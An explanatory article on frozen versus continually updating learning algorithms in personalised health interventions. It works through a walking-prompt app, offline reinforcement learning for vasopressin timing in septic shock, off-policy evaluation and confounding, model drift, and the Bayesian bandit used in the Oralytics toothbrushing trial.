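# Online and offline learning in personalised health interventions: what changes when a model keeps updating after deployment

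## What frozen and updating systems are

A personalised health intervention is treatment or support that software fits to the individual who receives it. For example, a phone app chooses when to suggest a walk, a pump sets an insulin dose, or a chatbot answers a question about diet. Many of these systems contain a statistical model whose numbers must be estimated from data. In offline learning, developers estimate these numbers from historical data and don't change them while the system is in use, so the system is frozen. In online learning, a term that doesn't refer to the internet here, the software keeps re-estimating the numbers using data from the people it treats, so the system is updating.

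A hypothetical 58-year-old woman with mildly raised blood pressure has a phone app that can suggest a short walk. At half past twelve on a Tuesday, she has been sitting at her desk for two hours and has had three suggestions in the past day. The app can send another or send nothing. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) describes a real app of this kind, HeartSteps, which makes this choice five times a day. The numbers below are illustrative.

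Suppose the developers fitted a simple model to an earlier group of users. According to that model, a midday suggestion adds 120 steps over the next half hour, minus 20 for each suggestion the person has had in the past day. This woman has had three, so the expected gain is 120 − (3 × 20) = 60 steps. Because the gain is positive, the app sends the suggestion. She is in a meeting and ignores it, and over the next four weeks she ignores nearly every other midday suggestion too. In week five she is again at her desk at half past twelve, after two hours of sitting and three suggestions in the past day. The frozen app does the same calculation, gets 60 and sends another suggestion.

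An updating app could start from the same 120 and 20 but re-estimate both every night with the day's results added. By week five the 120 has fallen to 45, so the sum is 45 − 60 = −15 and the app sends no suggestion. This spares her unwanted suggestions if her midday meetings are permanent. But if those four weeks were an unusual stretch at work, the app will hold back suggestions she might have welcomed.

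### The parts of a decision

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which software takes actions and learns from their results. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definitions. A decision point is a moment when the system selects an action. HeartSteps has five a day, while Oralytics, a toothbrushing app, and MiWaves, which helps young adults cut down on cannabis, each have two. The state is what the system has on record about the person at that moment, which in this example is the hour, the two hours of sitting and the three recent suggestions. The action is the option the system selects, here either sending a suggestion or sending nothing.

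The reward is the number the algorithm maximises, and it serves as a proxy for the health goal. In the second version of HeartSteps, the reward was the step count over the following 30 minutes, according to Gazi (2026), in *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)*. Short-term targets like this can be very different from the long-term goal. *Missing data in microrandomized trials* (2025) gives the example of MARS, a study of people trying to stop smoking. The long-term goal was seven consecutive days without smoking by week 12, but the target for each prompt was whether the person had used a self-regulation strategy in the past hour.

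A policy is the rule that turns a state into an action, or into a probability for each action. The parameters are the estimated numbers inside it, such as the 120 and the 20. With π for the policy, s for the state, a for the action and θ for the parameters, π(a | s, θ) is the probability of taking action a in state s. In a frozen system θ is a single set of numbers that the developers fixed before launch. In an updating system it needs a date, θₜ, because the estimate in force at decision point t draws on data that came in before t. (Researchers in behavioural medicine often write "tailoring variables" for the state, "intervention options" for the actions and "decision rule" for the policy.)

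Ghosh and colleagues distinguish online from offline algorithms by whether their parameters change during deployment. They define online algorithms as those that use data streaming in from users to learn the parameters of a model of health outcomes, updating the estimates repeatedly during deployment. Offline algorithms learn their parameters from historical data, after which the parameters "remain fixed throughout deployment". Ghosh and colleagues then divide an online algorithm into two components. The update procedure uses new data to compute new parameter values, and may run continuously, at fixed intervals or whenever some event triggers it. The decision rule uses the current parameters and the current state to choose an action. A frozen system runs only the decision rule during deployment, because its parameters were fitted before launch.

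The way a model was trained does not determine whether it is frozen or updating after deployment. Gazi and colleagues cite a program that beat champion human drivers at Gran Turismo, a realistic racing simulator. It learned entirely by reinforcement learning in simulation, and its developers then deployed it with no further updates. That was sensible for racing because the program could crash repeatedly in training without harm and the essentials of the problem barely change from one race to the next, but health interventions seldom have either advantage.

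### The range of arrangements

Frozen and updating are the ends of a range. The table takes the woman's app through five arrangements.

| Arrangement | What changes during use | Her midday suggestions by week eight |
|---|---|---|
| Fully frozen | No parameters | The same as in week one whenever her state is the same |
| Scheduled refit | All parameters, at each new release, after a check | The same until a release, then possibly different for every user at once |
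| Continuous updating of shared parameters | One set of numbers, re-estimated from all users' data | Fewer if most users ignore them at midday, even if she does not |
| Continuous updating for each individual | Her own set of numbers, re-estimated from her own data | Fewer if she ignores them |
| Fixed weights with a changing memory | Stored notes about her, which a chatbot's model takes in along with each message | Fewer if the notes mention her midday meetings |

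A system that is refit on a schedule is easy to misclassify because it is frozen between releases, yet over several years it may change as much as an updating one. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Diverging regulatory DNA in adaptive medical AI*, count scheduled refitting as a form of adaptation but separate it from mechanisms that update parameters in near real time. They do so because how often a model changes, and how much of it changes, affects both the risk and the chance that anyone can oversee it. Someone can test each quarterly release before it reaches patients, but with nightly updates people mostly have to check the update procedure in advance and the results afterwards.

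The choice between shared and individual parameters depends on how much data one person supplies. At five decision points a day, the system makes 280 decisions for the woman over eight weeks, only 56 of them at midday. Gazi and colleagues explain that pooling everyone's data steadies the early estimates but pulls each person's policy towards the population average. Partial pooling combines shared and individual components, so it falls between the two rows of the table. Gazi and colleagues also describe fully individual designs for an artificial pancreas (an automated insulin system), in which a model of one patient is updated with that patient's data alone.

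The chatbot is harder to classify. Its weights, the learned parameters of the language model, never change, so it is frozen by the definition of Ghosh and colleagues. Its user will still see it change, because the notes are part of the input. Gazi and colleagues remark that one can always define the state as the entire history up to the present. Under that definition, even the woman's updating app is a single fixed function from that history to an action. The boundary therefore depends partly on what counts as input. Asking whether anything re-estimates the parameters during use is still the most workable way to draw it, provided one also asks what the system stores.

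Real programmes combine these arrangements. The developers of HeartSteps used data from a six-week trial of the first version to choose a learning algorithm for the second. That algorithm updated its parameters while people used the app, and the developers are now using data from its run to help design the third version.

### Reacting is not learning

The word "adaptive" causes a lot of confusion. A just-in-time adaptive intervention (JITAI) is a digital intervention that decides, from a person's current state, whether and how to offer support at that moment. The usual reference, *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs) in Mobile Health* (Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2018), describes a design that fits the kind, amount and timing of support to a person's changing state and surroundings. Such a system adapts the support it offers, but its parameters can stay fixed.

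Engineers call applying a fixed formula to a changing input feedback control. A thermostat works this way, as does an insulin pump that uses a fixed formula to raise the dose after each high glucose reading. Both adjust their output to new readings, but neither learns from them, so their formulas are the same after a year of use.

Many just-in-time adaptive interventions (JITAIs) respond to new inputs with fixed rules, as a thermostat does. *Exploring the Acceptance of Just-in-Time Adaptive Lifestyle Support* (2025) describes one for people with type 2 diabetes. Users answer short questionnaires once or twice a day, if-then rules match the answers to suitable messages, and the software picks one of the matches at random. A system that uses machine learning in its rules can still be frozen. *Beyond the current state of just-in-time adaptive interventions in mental health* (2025) reviewed five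 systems that all used machine learning for their decision rules. One of them, SenseSupport, reached a decision point every five minutes. The review still found that the rules did not adapt, either from one user to another or within a user.

Some researchers define the term more strictly. The protocol *Advancing Understanding of Just-in-Time States for Supporting Physical Activity (Project JustWalk JITAI)* (2023) requires a JITAI to respond to the moment and also to use an algorithm to adapt to a person's changing needs over time. The diabetes system would probably fail that requirement. A buyer or reviewer can therefore learn very little from the label, and it is better to ask what the system would do if the same state recurred in three months.

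### Parameter updates and code changes

The update procedure changed the woman's 120 to 45 by following rules its designers had set beforehand, without a programmer stepping in. This matters in clinical trials because the algorithm counts as part of the intervention, as Ghosh and colleagues explain. The protocol has to specify it in advance, and investigators typically may not alter its logic once the trial has started. The update rule stays the same from the first participant to the last, even though the parameters can change every night.

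A code change can alter the rule even when the parameters are frozen. During the pilot study of MiWaves, the developers found a bug that made the algorithm get the time of day wrong at its decision points. They fixed the bug, tested the fix and released it under a new version number while the study was still running. They recorded the switch so that analysts could attribute each later decision to the right version. A frozen system could have had the same bug and needed the same repair.

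Redesign can change parts of a system that parameter updating cannot. Gazi reports that the second version of HeartSteps replaced the Jawbone wristband, which was no longer available, with a Fitbit watch, and added a measure of engagement with the app to the state. The second version targeted step counts, and the third will target people's feelings about physical activity. An update procedure can revise the weight on a variable it already has, but it cannot add a sensor or choose a different goal. Gazi argues for making such decisions between deployments, because unplanned changes during a deployment make it hard to say what intervention people received or to repeat the result.

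The distinction between frozen and updating systems is less clear in commercial use. Lee and colleagues note that developers may struggle to tell whether a routine recalibration of a model is maintenance or a modification that a regulator might need to review.

### What "locked" means

Regulators use the terms "locked" and "adaptive". The US Food and Drug Administration's 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, defined a locked algorithm as one that gives the same result each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process with two stages. In the learning stage, the algorithm derives a change from new data, and in the updating stage, the new version goes into use. The same inputs may then give different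 outputs before and after an update. Both stages happen within one night in the woman's app, but weeks of checking can separate them in a scheduled refit.

These definitions describe behaviour and do not exactly match the distinction between frozen and updating systems. The diabetes JITAI picks at random among suitable messages, so the same questionnaire answers can produce different texts even though the system never re-estimates its parameters. Language models that sample their words can also vary their output without updating. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, identifies outputs that "can vary and evolve" as a source of new risks. The FDA's present glossary still requires a locked model to give the same output for the same input, but it now explains that this is because the model's parameters or configuration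 cannot be updated. A chatbot can fail this test even though its weights are fixed.

A locked model can still be unsafe. According to the glossary, locking helps ensure consistent performance, but a model can be consistently wrong. Bélisle-Pipon, Couture and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes Artificial Intelligence Exceptional in Health Technology Assessment?*, reviewed the literature on how health agencies evaluate AI. They concluded that locked algorithms are easier to assess but not inherently safer, and can do more harm than adaptive ones if their training data are out of date. Adaptive algorithms need continual re-evaluation, which is expensive and which the agencies were not yet equipped to carry out.

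People who favour updating worry that a frozen model will stay in use after it becomes outdated. According to Gazi and colleagues, policies learned from earlier users often work poorly for new ones. A frozen model's inputs can also change, for instance when a manufacturer alters how its wristband counts steps. Others favour freezing because an updating model can change without anyone examining the change. An updating system's decisions shape the data it learns from next, and Ghosh and colleagues warn that a fault in such a loop can spread quickly without being noticed.

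## Learning a fixed policy from past data

In health care, offline reinforcement learning uses past treatment records to learn a fixed policy for a series of linked decisions. According to *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026), most reinforcement learning in health care works this way because letting an algorithm try out treatments on patients is usually too dangerous.

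Much of this work concerns septic shock, in which an infection drives blood pressure dangerously low. Doctors first give norepinephrine, a drug that tightens the blood vessels, and can then add vasopressin, but guidelines don't settle when to add it. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS; Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) used hospital records to learn a rule for the timing.

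### From records to a policy

Developers begin by choosing the states, actions and rewards. Kalimouttou and colleagues divided each patient's stay into one-hour steps, up to 120 hours after shock began. The state held 14 measurements that changed over time, such as vital signs and laboratory results, and fixed facts such as age. The action was whether to start vasopressin. The reward combined death in hospital with changes in blood pressure, norepinephrine dose, an organ failure score, and lactate, a blood marker that tends to rise when tissues lack oxygen.

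These choices can already go wrong. Zhao points out that a hospital record may show that a doctor ordered a drug but not whether a nurse gave it. Setting the reward also means judging how much a better lactate reading is worth compared with a life.

The next step is fitting. If an action matters only for the next half hour, as in the walking app, developers can fit an outcome model that predicts the reward of each action, and the policy picks the larger prediction. Vasopressin at hour three changes the patient's condition at hour four, so the value of an action has to include what follows. A common method estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward expected after taking action a in state s and choosing well from then on. It starts from a rough guess and goes through the records repeatedly, replacing each estimate with a better one:

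Q(s, a) ← average of [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the reward in that hour, s′ is the state an hour later, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available then. The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. With γ at 0.99 per hour, as in OVISS, a reward that arrives a day later keeps 79% of its weight, compared with 29% at 0.95. Once the estimates stop changing, the developers freeze the policy, which takes the action with the highest Q in each state.

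The maximum in that formula causes errors when the data are fixed. Suppose only three patients in some state received vasopressin early, and all three happened to survive. The estimate for that action will be too high, the maximum will select it, and the error will spread to the states that lead there. A system that learns only from past data can't correct the estimate by trying the action, as an updating system would. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives such inflated values for poorly supported treatments as the reason to use conservative Q-learning. That method adds a penalty during fitting that lowers the values of actions in general while raising those of actions that clinicians actually took.

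Simpler methods can also keep a policy close to the data. *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance* describes a herbal prescription policy that could recommend only treatment intensities that appeared in its developers' records. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) goes further by fitting a readable model of what clinicians usually do and building the recommended policy from it. However, a policy that stays close to current practice has little room to improve on it.

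### Estimating a policy's value before anyone uses it

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a new policy would do from data that a different policy produced. Call the old policy b and the new one π. If a person's record contains T decisions, its importance weight is

w = [π(a₁ | s₁) / b(a₁ | s₁)] × … × [π(a_T | s_T) / b(a_T | s_T)]

and the estimated value of the new policy, over n records with total rewards G₁ to Gₙ, is

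V = (w₁G₁ + … + wₙGₙ) / n

Records that the new policy would have been likely to produce count for more. Records that it would never have produced count for nothing.

Suppose an earlier version of the walking app flipped a fair coin at every decision point, and the developers now want to evaluate a deterministic policy, one that always takes the same action in the same state. Each logged decision has a 0.5 probability of matching the new policy. A match multiplies the log's weight by 1/0.5 = 2, and a mismatch multiplies it by zero. A log of 10 decisions, which covers two days of use, has a (1/2)¹⁰ or 1 in 1,024 chance of matching throughout, in which case its weight is 1,024. The average weight is still 1, so the method is right on average. But among 1,000 such logs, the developers should expect about one full match, and there is a 38% chance of finding none. With 5,000 logs, the whole estimate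 depends on about five people, so if one of them went hiking during those two days, the policy will look much better than it is. Over eight weeks, or 280 decisions, the chance of a full match falls to about 1 in 2 × 10⁸⁴.

Developers can reduce the problem in several ways. They can judge each decision only by the half hour after it. Half of all decisions then count, each with a weight of 2, but this ignores slow effects such as people tiring of prompts. They can also divide by the sum of the weights instead of by n, which adds a little bias but greatly reduces variation. *Computational medication regimen for Parkinson's disease using reinforcement learning* evaluates a drug policy with the stepwise version of this method, which weights each reward only by the decisions made up to that point.

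Doubly robust estimation adds an outcome model. For a single decision and a deterministic policy, each record contributes

Q(s, π(s)) + w · [r − Q(s, a)]

The first term is the model's prediction for the action the new policy would choose. The second corrects that prediction using the model's observed error in records where the old and new policies agree. The estimate is correct if either the outcome model or the probabilities in b are correct. *DeepEN* (2025), on tube feeding in intensive care, uses this estimator because importance weighting alone is so unstable.

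Hospital data don't record b, the probability that a doctor would choose a given treatment, so analysts have to estimate it. Even knowing b would not always help. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* describes a policy that withholds treatment from every critically ill sepsis patient. Doctors almost always treat these patients, so the records of the sickest get weights near zero. Their deaths then barely affect the estimate, and the policy scores very well even though it would be lethal.

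Zhao recommends reporting several estimators along with the effective sample size, meaning the number of equally weighted records that would give the same precision. In the coin-flip example, this is about n divided by 1,024. Overfitting is also a risk, because if a team tries many settings and reports the best score, that score will partly reflect luck. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, attribute overfitted policies and inaccurate evaluations in earlier work to the lack of a standard procedure.

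### Reasons that nobody wrote down

More data fixes the shortage of matching records but does not remove confounding, where an unrecorded factor influenced both the treatment and the outcome.

In an invented example, 200 patients have identical recorded states, and a drug has no effect on them. At the bedside, 100 of them look much worse, but the records don't capture this. Fifty of these 100 will die regardless of treatment, compared with 10 of the other 100. Doctors give the drug to 80 of the patients who look worse and 20 of the rest. Of the 100 treated patients, 40 + 2 = 42 die. Of the 100 untreated patients, 10 + 8 = 18 die. An algorithm trained only on the records will estimate that the drug more than doubles the risk of death, and will learn to withhold it. Conservative Q-learning does not prevent this error, because giving and withholding the drug are both common in the data.

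Confounding can also make a treatment look more effective than it is. For example, an attentive team may start a drug early and also notice a blocked line sooner, so the benefit of closer attention may be attributed to the drug. The ulcerative colitis paper acknowledges that patients whose care matched its policy may have had better outcomes because they were better managed in general.

Behavioural apps have an advantage because they can randomise their prompts. If the old app did so with known probabilities that depended only on the recorded state, no hidden factor can have influenced who got a prompt. Developers who expect to learn a fixed policy later should therefore randomise now and store the probabilities.

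### Sepsis and insulin policies

Much of the argument over such policies began with the AI Clinician, a 2018 system that learned doses of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) from intensive-care records. Its developers reported that patients died least often when their doctors' doses matched its advice. Critics doubted that anyone could tell from records whether the advice was good. The cardiovascular modelling paper cites work arguing that every off-policy method is unreliable for sepsis, and that even advanced ones may fail to separate obviously good policies from obviously bad ones. *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (Yu and Huang, 2023) still described evaluation as a severe challenge for the field.

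OVISS was a much larger attempt to answer such doubts. Kalimouttou and colleagues learned a rule for starting vasopressin from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals, then evaluated it on 628 other patients from those hospitals and 10,217 from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States. Under the rule, 87% of the patients from elsewhere would have received vasopressin, compared with the 31% who did. Vasopressin would also have been started at a lower norepinephrine dose (a median of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.37). Where doctors' hourly decisions matched the rule, the adjusted odds of death in hospital were 19% lower (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

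The team tested that result more thoroughly than most, and it didn't hold up in every test. Among patients whom both the rule and the doctors would treat, only 14% got vasopressin in the hour the rule recommended. In the 628 California patients, the confidence interval for the rule's advantage in reward ran from −48 to 129, which includes zero. With γ at 0.95, the odds ratio moved to 0.91 and was no longer statistically significant. The result also lost significance with two-hour steps or with equal weights on the parts of the reward. The team calculated that an unrecorded factor could explain the whole association if it were linked to both matching care and death by a risk ratio of 1.46. Something like the skill of a night shift could plausibly have links that strong.

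Clinicians were also wary of the size of the effect. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide to reading such studies, compares it with the result of pooled randomised trials of vasopressin-type drugs, which gave a relative risk of death of 0.95, with an interval that included 1 (no effect). In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical-care physician Natalie Achamallah cautioned that OVISS does not show that algorithms make these decisions better than clinicians.

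A randomised trial, VASSPR, has since tested the main implication. It compared adding vasopressin when the dose of norepinephrine or its equivalent reached 0.1 or 0.4 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Whole hospitals followed one threshold for a period and then switched to the other, according to *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Cluster-Crossover Randomized Trial*. The registry entry, *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial*, lists 2,050 participants. Starting vasopressin earlier reduced neither deaths nor other bad outcomes, according to results that came out in November 2026 and were reported in Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026).

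VASSPR did not test the OVISS rule, which also considers lactate, organ failure and the time since shock began, and might still identify patients who benefit. Doctors in the trial could also depart from their hospital's threshold, which would shrink any difference. But the rule recommended vasopressin for nearly nine in ten patients, and the trial's thresholds differed by more than the rule's median dose differed from the doctors'. If earlier treatment saved lives on anything like the scale OVISS suggested, the trial should probably have shown some sign of it, so confounding is now the likelier explanation for much of the 19%.

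Another set of records suggests the opposite. *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026) studied 155 patients at one hospital whose protocol set the threshold for starting vasopressin at 0.25. Doctors departed from the protocol for 57 of them. In that group, 47% of patients who got vasopressin before reaching the threshold developed an irregular heartbeat, compared with 13% of those who reached it but weren't given the drug. This subgroup is too small to settle much, and the doctors who started early may have seen something alarming in those patients.

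In insulin dosing, an algorithm's advice has been used to treat patients. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, published in 2023, describes RL-DITR, which learned from hospital records by first building a model of how patients' glucose responds to insulin. After testing the algorithm in simulations and in a blinded review against physicians' doses, the team used it to treat 16 inpatients. Mean daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre, and nobody had severe hypoglycaemia, a dangerous fall in blood sugar. But the trial had no comparison group, and glucose often falls under ordinary hospital care, so the results support a larger trial but provide little evidence on whether the algorithm doses better than a doctor.

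Prospective tests like these remain scarce. Zhao calls the field "rich in policies but poor in intervention evidence".

### Why freeze a policy

The vasopressin study also supports freezing a policy. Because the rule stayed the same, Kalimouttou and colleagues could run it on records from 227 hospitals, vary its assumptions and publish where it failed. A randomised trial may take years, and if the policy is frozen, doctors can adopt exactly the system that was used to treat patients at the start. With an updating system, this is guaranteed only if someone freezes a version of it.

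A fixed policy is also easier to document. An investigator who has the stored parameters and a patient's inputs can reproduce the recommendation the patient got, or its probability if the policy is random. If a fault turns up, the maker can identify everyone who used that version, withdraw it and restore the last good one. The maker of an updating system can do some of this by keeping every set of parameters, but there may be hundreds of sets, each affecting only a few people. A fixed policy also never gives a patient an inferior treatment just so that the algorithm can learn from it.

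### How frozen models decay

A frozen model does not adapt when the hospital using it changes. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four frozen models in routine use at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months.

The table compares their performance before launch with their performance from the seventh month of use. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who has the event above one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration slope measures whether predicted risks match actual frequencies. The ideal is 1, and lower values mean the predictions are too extreme.

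| Model | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on hospital wards | 0.82 → 0.78 | 1.01 → 0.71 |
| Sepsis alerts | 0.80 → 0.75 | 0.99 → 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 → 0.82 | 1.02 → 0.85 |
| Outcome risk from scans | 0.86 → 0.79 | 1.03 → 0.89 |

The decline in calibration was much more closely associated with missing and late inputs than with changes in the patients' demographics. On the wards, for example, patients' recorded characteristics were much the same, but recent vital signs and laboratory results were more often unavailable when the model ran.

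In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) replayed five years of emergency visits to Perth Children's Hospital in Australia through a model that predicts admissions. The frozen version's AUROC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024. Its average error in predicting daily bed demand rose from 2.73 beds to 10.6, at a hospital that admitted about 38 children a day from the emergency department. A version refitted every week had an error of 1.78 beds in 2024, so the data still contained the information needed to predict demand, but the frozen model no longer fitted the data well.

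Small administrative changes can do similar damage. *From prediction to practice* describes a model that predicted which patients would miss MRI appointments. Its AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.61 in a 13-month silent test, in which it made live predictions that staff did not act on. The model's most informative input was the stated reason for the appointment. Staff left it blank for 13 to 15% of appointments in the early training years, but for only 5 or 6% later.

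Some frozen models still rank patients well years after training. In *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, a Hong Kong model trained only on 2008 admissions reached an AUROC of 0.85 on patients from 2018, compared with 0.88 for one trained on 2017 data. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* found that a triage model frozen in 2017 averaged an AUROC of 0.875 over the next six years, compared with 0.893 when it was refitted every six months. But the frozen model's daily bed error, close to zero in the training data, averaged 7.42 over those years. A model's ranking of patients seems to deteriorate less than its risk estimates as conditions change, so a team that monitors only AUROC may not notice the worsening estimates for months.

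A policy's action often depends on the actual size of the estimated effect. The frozen walking app sends a suggestion whenever 120 minus 20 for each recent suggestion is above zero, so it keeps sending until the woman has had six in a day. If the true starting figure has fallen to 45, it should stop at three. The app still ranks her moments correctly, because a suggestion still works better when she has had fewer recently, but after three, four or five it sends another that makes her walk less. Its developers would have trouble noticing, because they see only how far she walked after each suggestion, not how far she would have walked without it.

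## Building an algorithm that updates during use

An updating app can compare what people do with and without a prompt if it sometimes withholds one at random. This is a form of exploration, which means taking actions that don't currently look best in order to learn their effects. Oralytics, the toothbrushing app, explores during treatment. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of the app that ran in Los Angeles from September 2023 to July 2024. Each of the 79 participants used the app and a toothbrush with sensors for 70 days. Before each person's usual morning and evening brushing times, the app either sent a prompt, such as a motivational message or feedback on recent brushing, or sent nothing. Every Sunday, the algorithm re-estimated a single set of parameters from all participants'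 data.

That gives only 140 decisions per person, and brushing time varies far more than a prompt is likely to change it. Participants didn't brush in 48% of sessions, and averaged 131 seconds when they did.

The designers therefore chose a contextual bandit, an algorithm that picks actions by their estimated immediate reward in the current state and learns from the result. This in effect sets the discount factor γ to zero. The method behind the vasopressin rule also counts later rewards, so it depends on how each action changes the next state. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) judged in *Oralytics Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that 140 noisy decisions were too few to learn this accurately. The designers partly made up for ignoring later rewards by lowering the reward when the app prompted someone who had already had many prompts that week.

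### The model behind each prompt

The algorithm represents a person's state as five numbers. The first is the time of day (0 for morning, 1 for evening), and the second is whether the person opened the app the day before (1 for yes, 0 for no). The third and fourth are weighted averages of brushing time and of prompts sent over the past week, with each session given 13/14 the weight of the one after it. Both averages are scaled from −1 to 1, where 0 means about 90 seconds of brushing for the third number and prompts at half of the sessions for the fourth. The fifth is always 1, which gives the model a constant term.

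A linear regression then predicts the reward. This is brushing time in seconds, less any time spent pressing too hard, capped at three minutes and reduced by the cost:

R = f(s)·α + A × f(s)·β + noise

Here f(s) is the list of five state numbers, and A is 1 if the app sent a prompt and 0 if it didn't. Both α and β are lists of five weights, and the dot means multiplying each state number by its weight and adding up the results. So f(s)·α is the expected reward without a prompt, and f(s)·β is the number of seconds a prompt adds in that state. The decision depends only on f(s)·β.

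The simple equation has a weakness. Suppose that in some states people brush longer than f(s)·α predicts, and that the app happens to send more prompts in those states. The regression could then credit the prompts with the extra brushing. Oralytics guards against this with action centring:

R = f(s)·α₀ + π × f(s)·α₁ + (A − π) × f(s)·β + noise

π is the probability with which the app sends a prompt in that state. If π is 0.8, the factor A − π is 0.2 in sessions with a prompt and −0.8 in sessions without one. Four sessions in five have a prompt, so on average the factor is (0.8 × 0.2) − (0.2 × 0.8) = 0. Because it averages zero in every state, an error in the predicted baseline can't pass for an effect of prompts. This works because the app sets π itself and stores it.

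### Updating the estimates

Oralytics uses Bayesian regression. Before the trial, the designers chose a prior, a probability distribution over the plausible values of each weight. Each Sunday, the algorithm combined the prior with the data collected so far to get an updated distribution, the posterior.

The prior came from a pilot study with nine people. For weights that looked important, the designers used the pilot's average and spread. They gave the others a mean of zero and half the pilot's spread, and they call the halving arbitrary. The only weight in β with a nonzero prior mean added 53 seconds to the expected effect of a prompt if the person had opened the app the day before. The pilot data also gave a negative constant term for the effect of prompts, which suggested that prompts tended to shorten brushing. The designers considered this implausible and set the term's prior mean to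 zero as well, although the algorithm could still learn a negative value.

Two formulas do the update:

Σ_post = (ΦᵀΦ/σ² + Σ_prior⁻¹)⁻¹

μ_post = Σ_post (ΦᵀR/σ² + Σ_prior⁻¹ μ_prior)

μ holds the mean of each weight and Σ describes the uncertainty around those means. Φ is a table with one row for each past session and one column for each of the model's 15 weights. R is now the list of rewards from those sessions, and σ² is the variance of the noise. In Oralytics σ² was 3,878, which makes the standard deviation about 62 seconds. Statisticians call the inverse of a variance its precision. The first formula adds the precision of the data to the precision of the prior, so uncertainty shrinks as sessions accumulate. The second averages the prior and the data, giving more weight to whichever is more precise.

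A simplified example needs only one weight, the effect of a prompt in seconds. Its prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, so the prior precision is 1/100. The noise has a standard deviation of 60. One person brushes 12 seconds longer on average in 20 sessions with a prompt than in 20 sessions without. The variance of that difference is 60²/20 + 60²/20 = 360, so its precision is 1/360. The posterior mean is

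12 × (1/360) / (1/360 + 1/100) ≈ 2.6 seconds

with a standard deviation of about 8.8. There is a 62% chance that prompts help this person. Nearly three weeks of use have barely moved the estimate.

Now suppose that 72 people each supply this much data and that their average gain is also 12 seconds. (Analyses of the Oralytics trial use 72 participants because a software fault spoiled the records of the other seven.) The variance falls to 360/72 = 5, and the posterior mean rises to

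12 × (1/5) / (1/5 + 1/100) ≈ 11.4 seconds

with a standard deviation of 2.2. It is now practically certain that prompts help. But the calculation assumes that a prompt has the same effect on all 72 people. If the effect varies, the certainty applies only to the average.

### From an estimate to a decision

In Thompson sampling, the algorithm chooses each action with a probability equal to its chance of being the best, given the data so far. In the example, one person's data give a 62% chance that a prompt is better than no prompt, so the app would send one 62% of the time. The 38% of sessions without a prompt provide the comparison, and their share shrinks as evidence for prompts builds up. With the pooled data, nearly every session would have a prompt.

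Oralytics uses a modified version called smooth posterior sampling. The ordinary version is erratic when prompts have no effect at all. The posterior then narrows around zero, but chance determines which side of zero most of it falls on. One run of a trial might end up sending prompts 10% of the time and a repeat of the same trial 90%. Smooth sampling replaces the sharp cut-off at zero with a curve:

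ρ(x) = 0.2 + 0.6 / (1 + c·e^(−bx))

Here x is the effect of a prompt in seconds, and the probability of sending one is the average of ρ(x) over the posterior. The curve rises from 0.2 to 0.8, so every decision keeps some randomness. The constant b = 0.515 sets the curve's steepness, and c shifts it sideways. Trella and colleagues give 0.3 as the probability for a prompt with no effect, which requires c = 5, the value on their graph. However, their text lists c = 3, which would make the probability 0.35.

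If prompts have no effect, the probability of sending one now settles near the same value in every repeat of the trial. With c = 5, the person in the example would get a prompt with a probability of about 0.49 using one person's data and about 0.79 using the pooled data.

### One person's data or everyone's

Oralytics uses full pooling, so everyone shares one model. The alternatives are no pooling, which gives each person a separate model, and partial pooling, which pulls each person's weights towards the group average, strongly at first and less as that person's data build up.

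The choice matters most for someone who differs from the group. In the table, the group still gains an average of 12 seconds from a prompt, but one person's records show a loss of 8 seconds. The table gives the estimated effect for that person and the probability that it is above zero, using the same prior and noise as before. The partial-pooling estimate assumes that individual effects vary around 12 seconds with a standard deviation of 10 seconds.

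| Pooling | After 40 sessions | After 140 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.7 seconds (42%) | −3.9 seconds (29%) |
| Partial | 7.7 seconds (81%) | 2.1 seconds (62%) |
| Full | 11.4 seconds (over 99%) | 11.8 seconds (over 99%) |

Only the separate model estimates that prompts probably don't help, and even after 70 days it gives a 29% chance that they do. The partially pooled estimate moves in the right direction but doesn't reach zero before the trial ends. A slow change is justified because, after 40 sessions, about one in seven people who truly gain 12 seconds would still show a loss of 8 seconds or more by chance. A separate model would treat those people as if prompts probably didn't work for them.

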